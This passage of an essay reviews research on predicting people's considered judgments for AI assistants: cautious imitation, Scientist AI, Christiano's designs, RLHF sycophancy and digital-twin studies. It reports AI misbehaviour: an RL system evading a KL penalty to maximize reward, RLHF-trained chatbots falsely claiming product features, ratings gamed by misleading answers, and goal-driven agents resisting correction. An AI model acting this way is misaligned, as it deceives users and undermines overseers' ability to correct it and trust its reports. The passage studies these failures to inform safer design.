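The theorem alone guarantees almost nothing about this example. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the upper limit on the sum of cubes would be about 2 × 10^50, so the machine could ask at all 32,768 steps. By another theorem, events that are very unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the machine acts. With the same figures, this is informative only for events whose probability starts with more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point. The practical case for the rule therefore rests on the small experiment and on the guarantee that actions the person would never take keep a probability of zero.

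That last theorem also requires the world to respond to an action the same way whether the person or the machine chose it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can expect to have an exactly correct hypothesis about a real person. They hope a good approximation would be enough but haven't proved it. They also acknowledge that they can't offer general guidance on choosing α.

### Applying the rule to considered judgment

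Considered judgment makes these assumptions harder to satisfy, because the person works with J's help. A correct hypothesis about the person's answers has to include J, the predictor itself. Reflective oracles show that such hypotheses can be consistent, but they don't show that a practical system would have one.

A more immediate problem is that the person may ask J sub-questions during a consultation. As with random consultation, these must not trigger further consultations, or the person might never finish. J would have to return "unsure" instead, leaving the person to manage without an answer. That seems workable, and the person would also know not to rely on J there.

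The rule also works less well for long answers. If the machine applies it to each word and has a 1% chance of asking each time, it finishes a 100-word answer without asking 37% of the time, but a 1,000-word answer only 0.004% of the time. It may ask even when the hypotheses agree on what the farmer would conclude and differ only in how he would phrase it. The rule is therefore better suited to a short list of decisions than to gigabyte files, unless someone finds a way to compare answers by their meaning.

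Cohen and colleagues describe work by Hoque and others (2021) that aims to make asking less of a burden by grouping questions together. The imitator starts asking when its estimated error passes one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. It asks more questions overall, but the farmer might prefer a busy week to an interruption every few days.

Asking only when the hypotheses disagree also can't replace random consultation. If every hypothesis on the list makes the same mistake, the machine doesn't ask. A random consultation can still expose the mistake, though perhaps only after a long time.

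### When something optimizes against the predictor

Predict only samples answers, so nothing pushes it toward the answers it is least reliable about. Many real systems do have such a push. For example, developers train a language model to imitate text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its score while penalizing it for departing too far from the original imitator. The person's own searches with J can have a similar effect.

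Cohen and colleagues (2024) examine whether the penalty keeps such a system close to the people it imitates. The usual measure of the departure is the KL divergence, the average amount of evidence that the system's actions would give an observer that they came from the system rather than the imitator.

Suppose the farmer would never burn down his barn, but an imitator that can't rule it out gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A system that burns the barn with that probability is at zero distance from the imitator but infinitely far from the farmer. A system that always burns it is only about 10 bits from the imitator, because 1,000 is about 2^10.

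Their main theorem shows that this is always possible with an ideal Bayesian imitator. For each hypothesis about the person, there is a slightly longer one that makes identical predictions until some simple event first happens, and then predicts whatever gets the most reward. If the switch takes 20 bits to describe, the longer hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the other's weight, because both have predicted everything in the log equally well. The system can wait for the event, incur a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, and maximize its reward from then on.

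More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. The paper proves that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers used Mixtral, an openly available language model, to play both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to earn rewards when the student's replies sounded positive, and gave it a fixed KL budget for each conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies earned a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget to start this pattern and very little to continue it.

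The smaller budget allowed behavior that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that human teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. Another language model compared transcripts and picked the original imitator over the trained teacher about 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger one.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Training found silence, a simple behavior that the imitator hadn't ruled out. In the theorem, though, the behavior is simple because it earns a high reward, which wasn't why silence was simple. The model is also weak by current standards.

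Replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one from the 2021 paper would solve the theoretical problem. The cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, as long as the correct hypothesis is on its list. A limit on the distance from it is therefore at least as strict as a limit on the distance from the person. In the barn example, the cautious imitator gives the fire zero probability, so any finite limit rules it out. However, the system would sometimes have to ask instead of acting, and staying close to human behavior may keep it from doing much better than humans.

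### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's coauthors, has proposed building a whole AI system around cautious Bayesian prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, called Scientist AI. One part would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty explicitly and have no goals in the world. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the idea.

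Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for another system by estimating whether a proposed action would cause harm. Suppose there are three theories, with weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, under which the probability of harm is 0.1%, 1% and 40% respectively. The average is about 2.3%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would let the action through. A cautious guardrail would count the third theory as plausible and block the action. This is similar to the lowest-probability rule, except that the guardrail uses the highest plausible probability of harm instead of the lowest probability that the person would approve.

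Scientist AI estimates what is true, including what would cause harm, while considered judgment (J) estimates what a person would conclude. Scientist AI therefore doesn't inherit the farmer's mistake about taxes, but somebody still has to define harm. The 2025 paper set out a research plan, not a working system. Nobody can keep track of every plausible theory, which is an obstacle for this plan as it is for the cautious imitator.

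### Whether present models are uncertain in the right way

A language model normally outputs one set of probabilities, which isn't enough to apply the rule. Suppose a model gives "sell" and "keep" 50% each. All its hypotheses may agree that the farmer tosses a coin over such decisions, in which case there is no point in asking him. But the model would give the same probabilities if half of its weight were on "he will certainly sell" and half on "he will certainly keep", and then he should always be asked.

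Good calibration doesn't solve this. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions before the final stages of training, and less so afterwards. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be confidently wrong about the few questions that matter most, because calibration is an average over many questions.

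The obvious substitute is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose disagreement is used as a proxy for disagreement between hypotheses. Menda and colleagues (2019) had an imitator defer to its demonstrator when the members of an ensemble disagreed enough, and found that this made the imitator more robust. But they worked in environments that restart, where a missed warning does no lasting harm.

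Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody knew a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator, and that no leading language model had been trained on this principle. They thought ensembles might be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they were reluctant to endorse them without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

For now, disagreement between models is a useful reason to consult the person, but agreement does not make it safe to skip asking. Five models trained on the same thousand answers about crops and machinery might all predict that the farmer cares only about money. If the machine relied on their agreement, it would sell his grandfather's field without asking him.

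## Making do with a weaker predictor

A cautious machine with a weak predictor would make uncertain predictions about most questions, so it would have to consult the farmer constantly. In *Automated assistants*, a follow-up post on Arbital, Christiano looks for a way to keep the basic design with a more realistic predictor, such as a neural network that reproduces the user's judgments. His main idea is to give the predictor easier things to predict.

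### Why finished answers are hard to predict

When the user asks "Which direction is home?", the assistant usually answers without a consultation or anyone looking at a map, so the predictor has to get from GPS and compass readings to "Northwest" in one step. Practice on the same question doesn't make this easy, because the answer changes as the user moves.

Suppose the user's town has 10,000 blocks and the predictor can only memorize answers, so it needs an example from every block. A consultation is triggered by 1% of commands, and in half of those cases the assistant asks the user about the current command, which is one command in 200. Collecting the examples would take about two million commands, even if no block came up twice. A predictor that works out the geometry would need far fewer examples, but it would be doing the navigation itself.

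Christiano also imagines a predictor that takes a description of what a machine should do and outputs a design for it. To succeed with all sorts of machines, it would have to use its computing power strategically and carry out complicated reasoning. He points out that people wouldn't normally call this a predictor, and that it already raises concerns about robustness and control. Starting from a predictor is appealing partly because it only predicts, but less so if good predictions require something more like an agent.

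### Predicting the next step

People usually answer a question in several steps. They look at the situation, do something that changes it, and look again. Christiano's first technique is to train the predictor on these steps.

The predictor receives a context, which consists of the current command (Christiano's example is "Will it rain tomorrow?") and everything the user has entered or observed while working on it. It outputs a response, which is either a command to carry out now or the next command in the final answer. The assistant carries out the response, adds the result to the context and repeats the process.

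| Context | Response |
|---|---|
| The question | Get the location from the GPS |
| The question and the coordinates | Look up the forecast for those coordinates |
| The question, the coordinates and the forecast | Display "25%" |

Christiano thought existing technology could already learn mappings this simple. A consultation also supplies more data this way, because every command the user enters becomes an example.

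The user can make the steps even smaller by spelling out what they would normally do in their head. To answer "Is 3 × 8 more than 5 × 5?", they can ask for 3 × 8, then for 5 × 5, and then whether 24 is more than 25. Predicting that the user will ask for 3 × 8 is much easier than predicting that the final answer is no. With digits from 1 to 9, there are 6,561 questions of this form, but they split into only 81 products and 1,296 comparisons between results, always by the same rule.

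But more steps create more opportunities for error. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, all 20 are right only about 82% of the time. A wrong step also changes the context, perhaps into one that the user would never have reached and that the log doesn't cover.

Christiano has two other reservations. The first is that human demonstrations are expensive, and for some tasks it costs less to have a machine learn by trial and error. A backgammon program can play millions of games against itself for much less than it costs to hire experts. The second is that the assistant has to work the way the user does. This doesn't matter if the predictor is weaker than a person, but it limits a stronger one, which might otherwise use a shortcut.

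### Metaprediction

Christiano's second technique addresses both reservations. The assistant normally carries out a command by having the predictor, P, predict how the user would carry it out. With this technique, the assistant instead carries out a second command, "Predict how the user would carry out this command," by having P predict what the user would do if they received that second command. Christiano calls this metaprediction.

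Suppose the question is whether the farmer would sell his north field. A direct call to P returns "sell" or "keep". With metaprediction, P predicts the steps the farmer would take to predict his own answer. He might look up what he did about earlier offers, list how this one differs, and check whether the field has a history in his family. The assistant then carries out these steps. P no longer needs much information about the north field, because it only has to predict how the farmer would investigate such a question. The same method works for many other questions.

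The method can be much more sophisticated than any that P uses internally. Christiano suggests that it could use a causal model of the user, reason from similar situations, or combine several predictors. Following the user's own steps is one possible method, so Christiano's first technique is a special case of his second. The user can also teach the assistant when to follow those steps and when to skip them. Christiano thinks teaching P new ways to predict might replace most of the work of programming an AI.

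The assistant could also predict how the user would carry out "Predict how the user would carry out this command", and so on. At some point it has to call P directly, or the regress would never end, like the tower of Hughs. Even a finite number of levels can take a lot of computation. If every method has four commands and each command gets its own metaprediction, ten levels lead to about a million calls.

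Christiano doesn't settle when to stop, but in writing about a related design he explains why a system must take some steps without first asking what the person would want. A program moves a number from one register to another because that is its next instruction. It can't first work out whether the user would approve, because that would also involve moving numbers between registers.

Metaprediction depends on how good the person's methods are. If the farmer understands his own decisions poorly, his method for predicting them may be worse than a direct guess. An error in a method also affects every question that uses it, but this makes the error easier to find, because a consultation about any of those questions may expose it. Christiano expects the process to be difficult to start, because the assistant needs to be fairly good at prediction before it can help anyone improve it.

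### Decisions the person could understand

The assistant may make millions or billions of small decisions, and each is supposed to match what the user would have recommended. This seems to require the user to understand every algorithm, data format and convention the assistant uses.

Christiano answers that the user only has to be able to understand a decision if the assistant asks about it. They can learn what they need at that point, for example by reading the documentation for an algorithm, taking a tutorial on a data format, or getting a briefing on what the assistant has done so far. Users who don't want to be involved can rely on a database of default answers, and only a few people need to supervise the whole reasoning process.

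As a result, the assistant has to document itself. If it adopted a new data format without a usable explanation, the user wouldn't know what to recommend, and P would have no useful recommendation to predict. Christiano notes that with a good enough P, changing the documentation is enough to change the assistant. P predicts how the user would act after reading the new version, so its predictions change immediately, even if the user never actually reads it.

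He adds that the documentation won't mislead unless the user intends it to. This seems too optimistic, because documentation can contain honest mistakes, and a mistake on a rarely read page could affect millions of decisions before a consultation reveals it.

Some decisions may also be impossible to explain. Christiano has since described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that its overseer can't follow. The overseer can approve the design without understanding it, or refuse and give up everything the AI can do but can't explain. In the follow-up post, he guesses that requiring explanations has very little downside once a system can describe its own behavior well, but says he doesn't know.

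### Imitation or ratings

Someone has to train P, however many levels of metaprediction there are, and Christiano considers two ways to do it. In the first, P learns to imitate the responses people gave in each context. In the second, people rate possible responses and P learns to produce ones that get high ratings. He thinks the two are essentially equivalent if there are only a few possible responses, but otherwise they can lead to very different systems.

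Imitation is risky when P is too weak to determine what the person would really do, because its best guess may be a terrible thing to do. Suppose a machine has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and its operator knows whether the bridge is sound. The operator would answer "cross" if it is and "take the detour" if it isn't. The machine lacks this information, so it predicts "cross" with probability 99%, although a short detour would be much wiser.

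Ratings can express how bad each mistake is. Suppose the machine thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if it crosses, and the operator gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.999 to a detour. The expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.999 for the detour, so the machine takes the detour. This works only if the operator takes the machine's uncertainty into account when choosing ratings. If the operator always gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to everything else, the machine crosses.

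Ratings are risky when P is strong, because the system may find responses that people rate highly for bad reasons. These responses could fool the person or interfere with the rating process, and they may even be the highest-rated of all. A system that maximizes ratings searches for such responses, whereas an imitator would produce them only as often as the person would.

Most real predictors are strong in some ways and weak in others, and people don't know exactly which. Christiano would like to combine the benefits of ratings and imitation but doesn't know how. He guesses that either can work because it applies only to P, at the lowest level. With ratings, designers can keep P too simple for ingenious deception, and people can use the assistant's help to evaluate its responses. With imitation, people can simplify their own decisions and choose procedures that still work when P misunderstands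 something.

### Approval-directed agents

Ratings are also central to Christiano's approval-directed agents. He describes an agent, Arthur, who takes the action he thinks his overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly after considering it at length.

This differs from pursuing a goal Hugh has chosen. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh would consider good, even if other moves are more likely to win. He acts only on ideas that both he and Hugh can appreciate, so the less capable of the two limits how well he plays. To address this limit, Christiano proposes starting with a simple agent and a human overseer, then using increasingly capable assistants to improve the overseer along with the agent.

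In return, he expects errors to be less harmful. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, but has no reason to hide it. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction, because correction would make that goal harder to achieve.

Arthur could still find an action that Hugh overrates. Christiano suggests making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for mistakes in his ratings, so Arthur wouldn't carry one out. This is appealing, but it requires control over how Arthur thinks, and ordinary training on ratings rewards only his outputs.

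### Trained versions of HCH

The choice between imitation and ratings leads to two versions of HCH that people could actually train. As Christiano defines them in *Humans Consulting HCH*:

- HCHᴾ is what a prediction algorithm P predicts a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Christiano's J is a system of this kind.
- max-HCHᴬ is what a learning algorithm A outputs when it maximizes the score given by a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ.

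He also defines a third version, in which a market estimates what the person would say.

Maximizing the score that a person gives with max-HCHᴬ's help differs from maximizing the score that the ideal HCH would give. Christiano thinks maximizing the ideal HCH's score is much more likely to produce good actions, and says it is essentially the abstract approval-direction he described earlier. But nobody can run the ideal HCH to get its scores for training. HCHᴾ and max-HCHᴬ need only a real person with access to the current system.

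Even these can only approximate their definitions. A commenter on the same post suggests building HCHᴾ in rounds, starting with a prediction of the person alone and training each later version on the one before. The definition describes the limit of this process, which would take infinitely many rounds to reach.

None of these systems can be more capable than the algorithm behind it. Christiano intuitively thinks max-HCHᴬ can probably match its algorithm, but he is less confident that HCHᴾ can. One reason to agree is that people can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have produced, such as a short proof, and a maximizer can exploit this while an imitator can't. But the maximizer can also exploit bad answers that people mistake for good ones. Christiano sees the same tension in how people use these systems, since a more guarded person gets less out of them but is more likely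 to get results that reflect their interests.

### What ratings do to a language model

Current language models combine the two approaches. Developers first train a model to predict text by a huge number of authors. They then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also reward success at tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests.

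Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of this training. If the original model gives answer y to question x with probability π(y | x), and the answer's reward is r, the new probability is proportional to

π(y | x) × e^(βr),

where β measures how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. The new model is still based on a predictor, but its probabilities are no longer predictions unless β is zero or every answer gets the same reward.

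Suppose the farmer wrongly believes that wheat prices always recover within a year. A good predictor gives a 20% chance that he would still believe this after three days of work. But he likes answers that agree with him and gives them one extra point. If β is 2, the odds of agreement are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, which raises the chance of agreement from 20% to 65%. The argument that perfect prediction leads to J = R[J] no longer applies, because the model's answers don't have the same probabilities as his considered ones. If the original chance of agreement had been 1%, it would have risen to only about 7%, so the effect is smaller when the original model is confident.

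Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On these, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common as the number of answers grew, while on the rest it made agreement less common. The scores therefore favored the truth more often than not, but training on them would still make many answers worse.

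One possible reason is that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. They haven't tested this, but it matters here because a farmer training his own assistant would do both. They also propose reducing the reward for agreeing answers just enough that training doesn't make agreement with false beliefs more common. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training.

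### Ratings given in hindsight

A rating can also be wrong because the person gives it too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to wait until the person has seen the consequences. They built a simulated shop in which a chatbot helps customers choose among three products. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but has to rely on the chatbot to find out which products have it.

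They measured how well the customer did as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $500 when a suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8.

During training, a larger language model played both the customer and the rater. In ordinary RLHF, it rated the chatbot right after the conversation. In the new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it rated the chatbot only after being told how the simulated purchase had turned out. A false claim about the product could still lead to a purchase, but it couldn't change what the rater was told afterwards.

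The researchers then had 200 people use the two chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

| Average result | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did | −0.16 | 0.43 |
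| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so nobody could tell from them which chatbot was better. On average, customers of the RLHF chatbot would have been better off buying nothing.

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied the information a chatbot had about the cheapest product. When the chatbot had no information about the required feature, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The team also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that RLHF had mostly made it less likely to report the truth, rather than less able to identify it.

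This would be a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to consult the farmer when it is unsure. When it had no information, the chatbot expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of cases before RLHF and only 9.7% after. Writing out the reasoning first wasn't a reliable remedy. In separate tests on several other models, it increased empty rhetoric and statements that were true but misleading.

Hindsight worked well in the shop because the outcome was simple and arrived immediately. It may take twenty years to learn whether the farmer should have sold his field, and a simulation of those years could be wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations will need other forms of hindsight. They also used small models and trained them with simulated customers.

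### How large the effect is

Other experiments suggest that the shop may be an unusually bad case. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on the choices of 20 simulated people, who repeatedly picked the better of two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Training usually made the models more popular, and harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, but some of the increases were small in absolute terms. In one model, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% in one model but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in the other.

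A well-known earlier result is also in doubt. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF made a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. One of its tasks was to answer questions about a long story. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the paper's code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding right.

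When Chandna and colleagues provided the full stories and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but left out part of the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as it had in the original experiment. They repeated only one of the original settings and didn't rerun the study with human raters. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but their result suggests that the incentive does much less harm when an honest answer is available and the rater has the information to recognize it.

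Checking answers directly avoids some of the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that people will trust the right ones. The 2024 paper also reports on models trained only on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the story questions, their explanations were often unconvincing, so people tended to say they were unsure. Nobody has an answer key for the farmer's field, and his own considered answer is the closest substitute.

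## How well people's considered answers can be predicted so far

The farmer's considered answer can also be used to score the predictor. In the Arbital post on the counterfactual loop, Christiano suggests a test in which researchers record the context of a decision, let people deliberate about it at length, and check whether an AI predicts the outcome of the deliberation better than a human who has to decide on the spot.

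Christiano had in mind decisions that people make quickly or under emotional pressure. A machine with a weak understanding of people might predict their calm verdict better than they can in a hurry. He thinks such a result would substantially weaken the objection to automated decisions. He also thinks an autonomous weapon that passed the test would answer the most common human-rights concerns about such weapons, although he worries more that they make killing cheaper and less risky.

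J needs to do much better than pass this test. If the farmer's hurried answer matched his considered one 60% of the time and Predict matched it 65% of the time, Predict would pass and still get 35% of his answers wrong. But the test is right to ask for predictions of what someone concludes after long deliberation. Most experiments on predicting individuals use an easier target, the answer someone gives to a survey question within seconds. They measure how much a machine can learn about one person, so they bear on the proposal only indirectly.

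### Slow judgments from fast ones

Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute tried to predict the judgments people reach by deliberating. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* defines a slow judgment as one that requires time and resources, such as deciding whether a defendant is guilty. If each judgment takes five hours, a large set of examples is impractical to collect. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) therefore collected many fast judgments and used them to help predict slow ones.

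Volunteers did two tasks. In the first, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the second, they judged whether a political statement was true and could search the web. In both, they answered with a probability and could revise it twice as they got more time. The first task allowed 15 seconds, then another 60, then another 180, and the second allowed 30, then another 90, then another 360. A "slow" judgment therefore took at most about four minutes in the first task and eight in the second, and often less, because people could stop early.

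The estimation task had 619 participants and 2,379 questions, and the political task had 594 participants and 1,769 statements. In each task, the median participant answered only five questions. Algorithms then predicted slow judgments that the researchers had held back. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
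| The correct answer, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| People's average judgment, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| Best algorithm, trained with all available slow judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, trained with about 3% of them | 0.112 | 0.127 |

An error of 0.098 means predictions were typically off by 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. On political statements, the best algorithm was typically off by 35 points. Fast judgments partly replaced slow ones, since the algorithms kept some of their small advantage after nearly all the slow examples were removed.

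A predictor that always gave the correct answer with certainty did much worse at predicting people's answers than one that always said 50%, because people were often unsure and sometimes wrong.

When all the slow judgments were available, the algorithm with the lowest error pooled everyone's judgments of the same question, ignoring the question's wording and who was answering. It could therefore predict what people in general would conclude about a question others had already answered, which is little use to a machine that has to predict one farmer's answer to a new question.

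Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unlikely to make a good testing ground because fast and slow judgments were too similar, differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and there were too few questions for the algorithms to learn from the wording. The baselines don't include using a person's own 15-second answer to predict their slow one, which is the comparison Christiano's test needs. Current language models could answer many of these questions directly, so the 2018 scores probably understate what a machine could do now.

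### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

People can also act as the predictor, and one exploratory experiment had them predict real considered judgments. On Foretold, an online prediction platform, volunteers and paid crowdworkers forecast what the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand would conclude about claims about the industrial revolution, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate had favored industrialization more than continental Europe's. She then investigated a random sample of the claims. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would check, so they had a reason to predict all of them carefully. Christiano's ideas inspired this use of random sampling.

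One group of forecasters, from communities interested in forecasting, made combined predictions that scored about as well as assigning a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred. The crowdworkers and Van Nostrand's own initial guesses scored about as badly as assigning that outcome 5%. The forecasting group therefore predicted her conclusions far more accurately than she had before she started work. This resembles Christiano's comparison, with her initial guesses in place of the hurried human's and the forecasters in place of the machine.

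Money spent on the better forecasters reduced uncertainty about 73% as much as the same amount spent on Van Nostrand's research, and money spent on the crowdworkers made the estimates worse. The method might become cheaper with more claims, because she could investigate a smaller share of them.

She also read some of the forecasters' comments while she worked, so the forecasters may have influenced the judgments they were predicting. This is the same feedback that J creates, and it makes the forecasts' accuracy hard to interpret. The experiment was small, and its organizers didn't consider any single result very robust.

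### Verdicts after guided reflection

A system can help someone work out their standards in a short conversation, rather than over days of deliberation, and then apply those standards to new cases. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested this with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*.

In the first study, 21 participants watched a software agent gather apples on a grid shared with three other agents, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The chatbot suggested which features of the agent's behavior they seemed to care about and which others they might consider. The participants explained why those features did or didn't matter. This took about 16 minutes on average, and they then labeled 50 more episodes.

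A language model used each person's reflective conversation to predict whether they would label each episode respectful or disrespectful. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on the two kinds of episode, was 68%. A similar system given the person's examples and explanations but no reflective conversation scored 59%, as did a small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels. A network trained on everyone's labels scored 48%, no better than chance, which suggests that people meant different things by respect.

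In the second study, nine participants judged what a self-driving car should do when any choice would harm someone. Reflection raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, though with so few people the gain could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 27 points. Here a network trained on 30 labels per person did better than the reflective system, with an accuracy of 79% when trained only on each person's own labels and 77% when trained on everyone's.

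The reflective system's main advantage seems to be that it needs few examples. It used four from each person in the first study and six in the second. This would be valuable for considered judgment, where each example takes days of work.

But participants in the first study labeled 50 episodes in less than 14 minutes, or about 16 seconds each. The system was therefore predicting quick judgments by people who had recently thought about their criteria.

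Some participants also changed their definition of respect because of the chatbot's suggestions. They gave their labels after talking with the chatbot, and only the reflective system had access to that conversation, so part of the gain may come from predicting changes the conversation caused.

### Simulations of individual people

With language models, researchers can use much more information about a person. They give a model someone's survey answers or interview transcript and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. They often call the result a digital twin.

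Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. They repeated the test, games and survey two weeks later.

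The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the original one, for the main simulations. The researchers withheld each person's answer to the question that the model had to predict. These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey:

| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
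| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Their interview | 69.4% |
| Their interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Their own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting from demographics was barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and people's own consistency. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did slightly better, at 75.2%.

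An earlier version of the study became known for 85% accuracy, but that figure was the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The same calculation gives about 92% for the new version. It makes even generic predictions look good, giving 76% for a simulation that uses only demographics.

A predictor can also match people's answers more often than people repeat them. Suppose the farmer answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten, with chance deciding each time. Two of his answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, but someone who always guesses "yes" is right 90% of the time. A perfect version of Predict would match him 82% of the time, because it samples its answers instead of choosing the most likely one. The repeat rate is therefore a sensible target for Predict, provided that people aren't just remembering their earlier answers.

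The simulation succeeded partly by finding answers that people had already given in other words. The interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Randomly deleting 80% of the transcript lowered the interview-based accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The interview and survey didn't improve predictions in the economic games, which involved decisions such as how much money to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people repeated the games, their own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players acted more like people trying to maximize their earnings than the real players did.

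This is discouraging for a machine that has to act on someone's decisions as well as report their opinions. The games didn't test how people decide after long deliberation. People may become more rational as they deliberate, which would make the excessive rationality matter less for predicting considered judgment, but someone who thinks for three days about sharing money may well decide to be generous.

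### Typical answers and individual ones

A model can score well without learning anything about each person. Suppose three farmers answer a question with 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model predicts 5 for all of them. Researchers often measure accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. On this measure, the model scores about 89%, although it can't tell the farmers apart.

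Correlation across people addresses this by measuring whether people who give higher answers also have simulations that give higher answers. It can differ greatly between two models with almost the same accuracy, as it did for twins built from Twin-2K-500.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) introduced a public dataset of 2,058 US participants, who spent an average of 2.42 hours answering 500 questions. According to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the dataset also has 88 held-out questions from 17 tasks for testing predictions. The original digital twins, which simulate individual participants, predicted held-out answers with about 72% accuracy. That is 88% of the consistency participants showed when they answered the same questions again.

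In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The participants and their twins answered the same questions, which measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
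|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with a language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

More than two hours of survey answers gave no statistically significant improvement in accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which summarizes the study, notes that the twins also varied less than the people did in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

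If Predict fell back on what a typical farmer of the same age and income would do, it could mispredict the farmer's answer about his grandfather's field.

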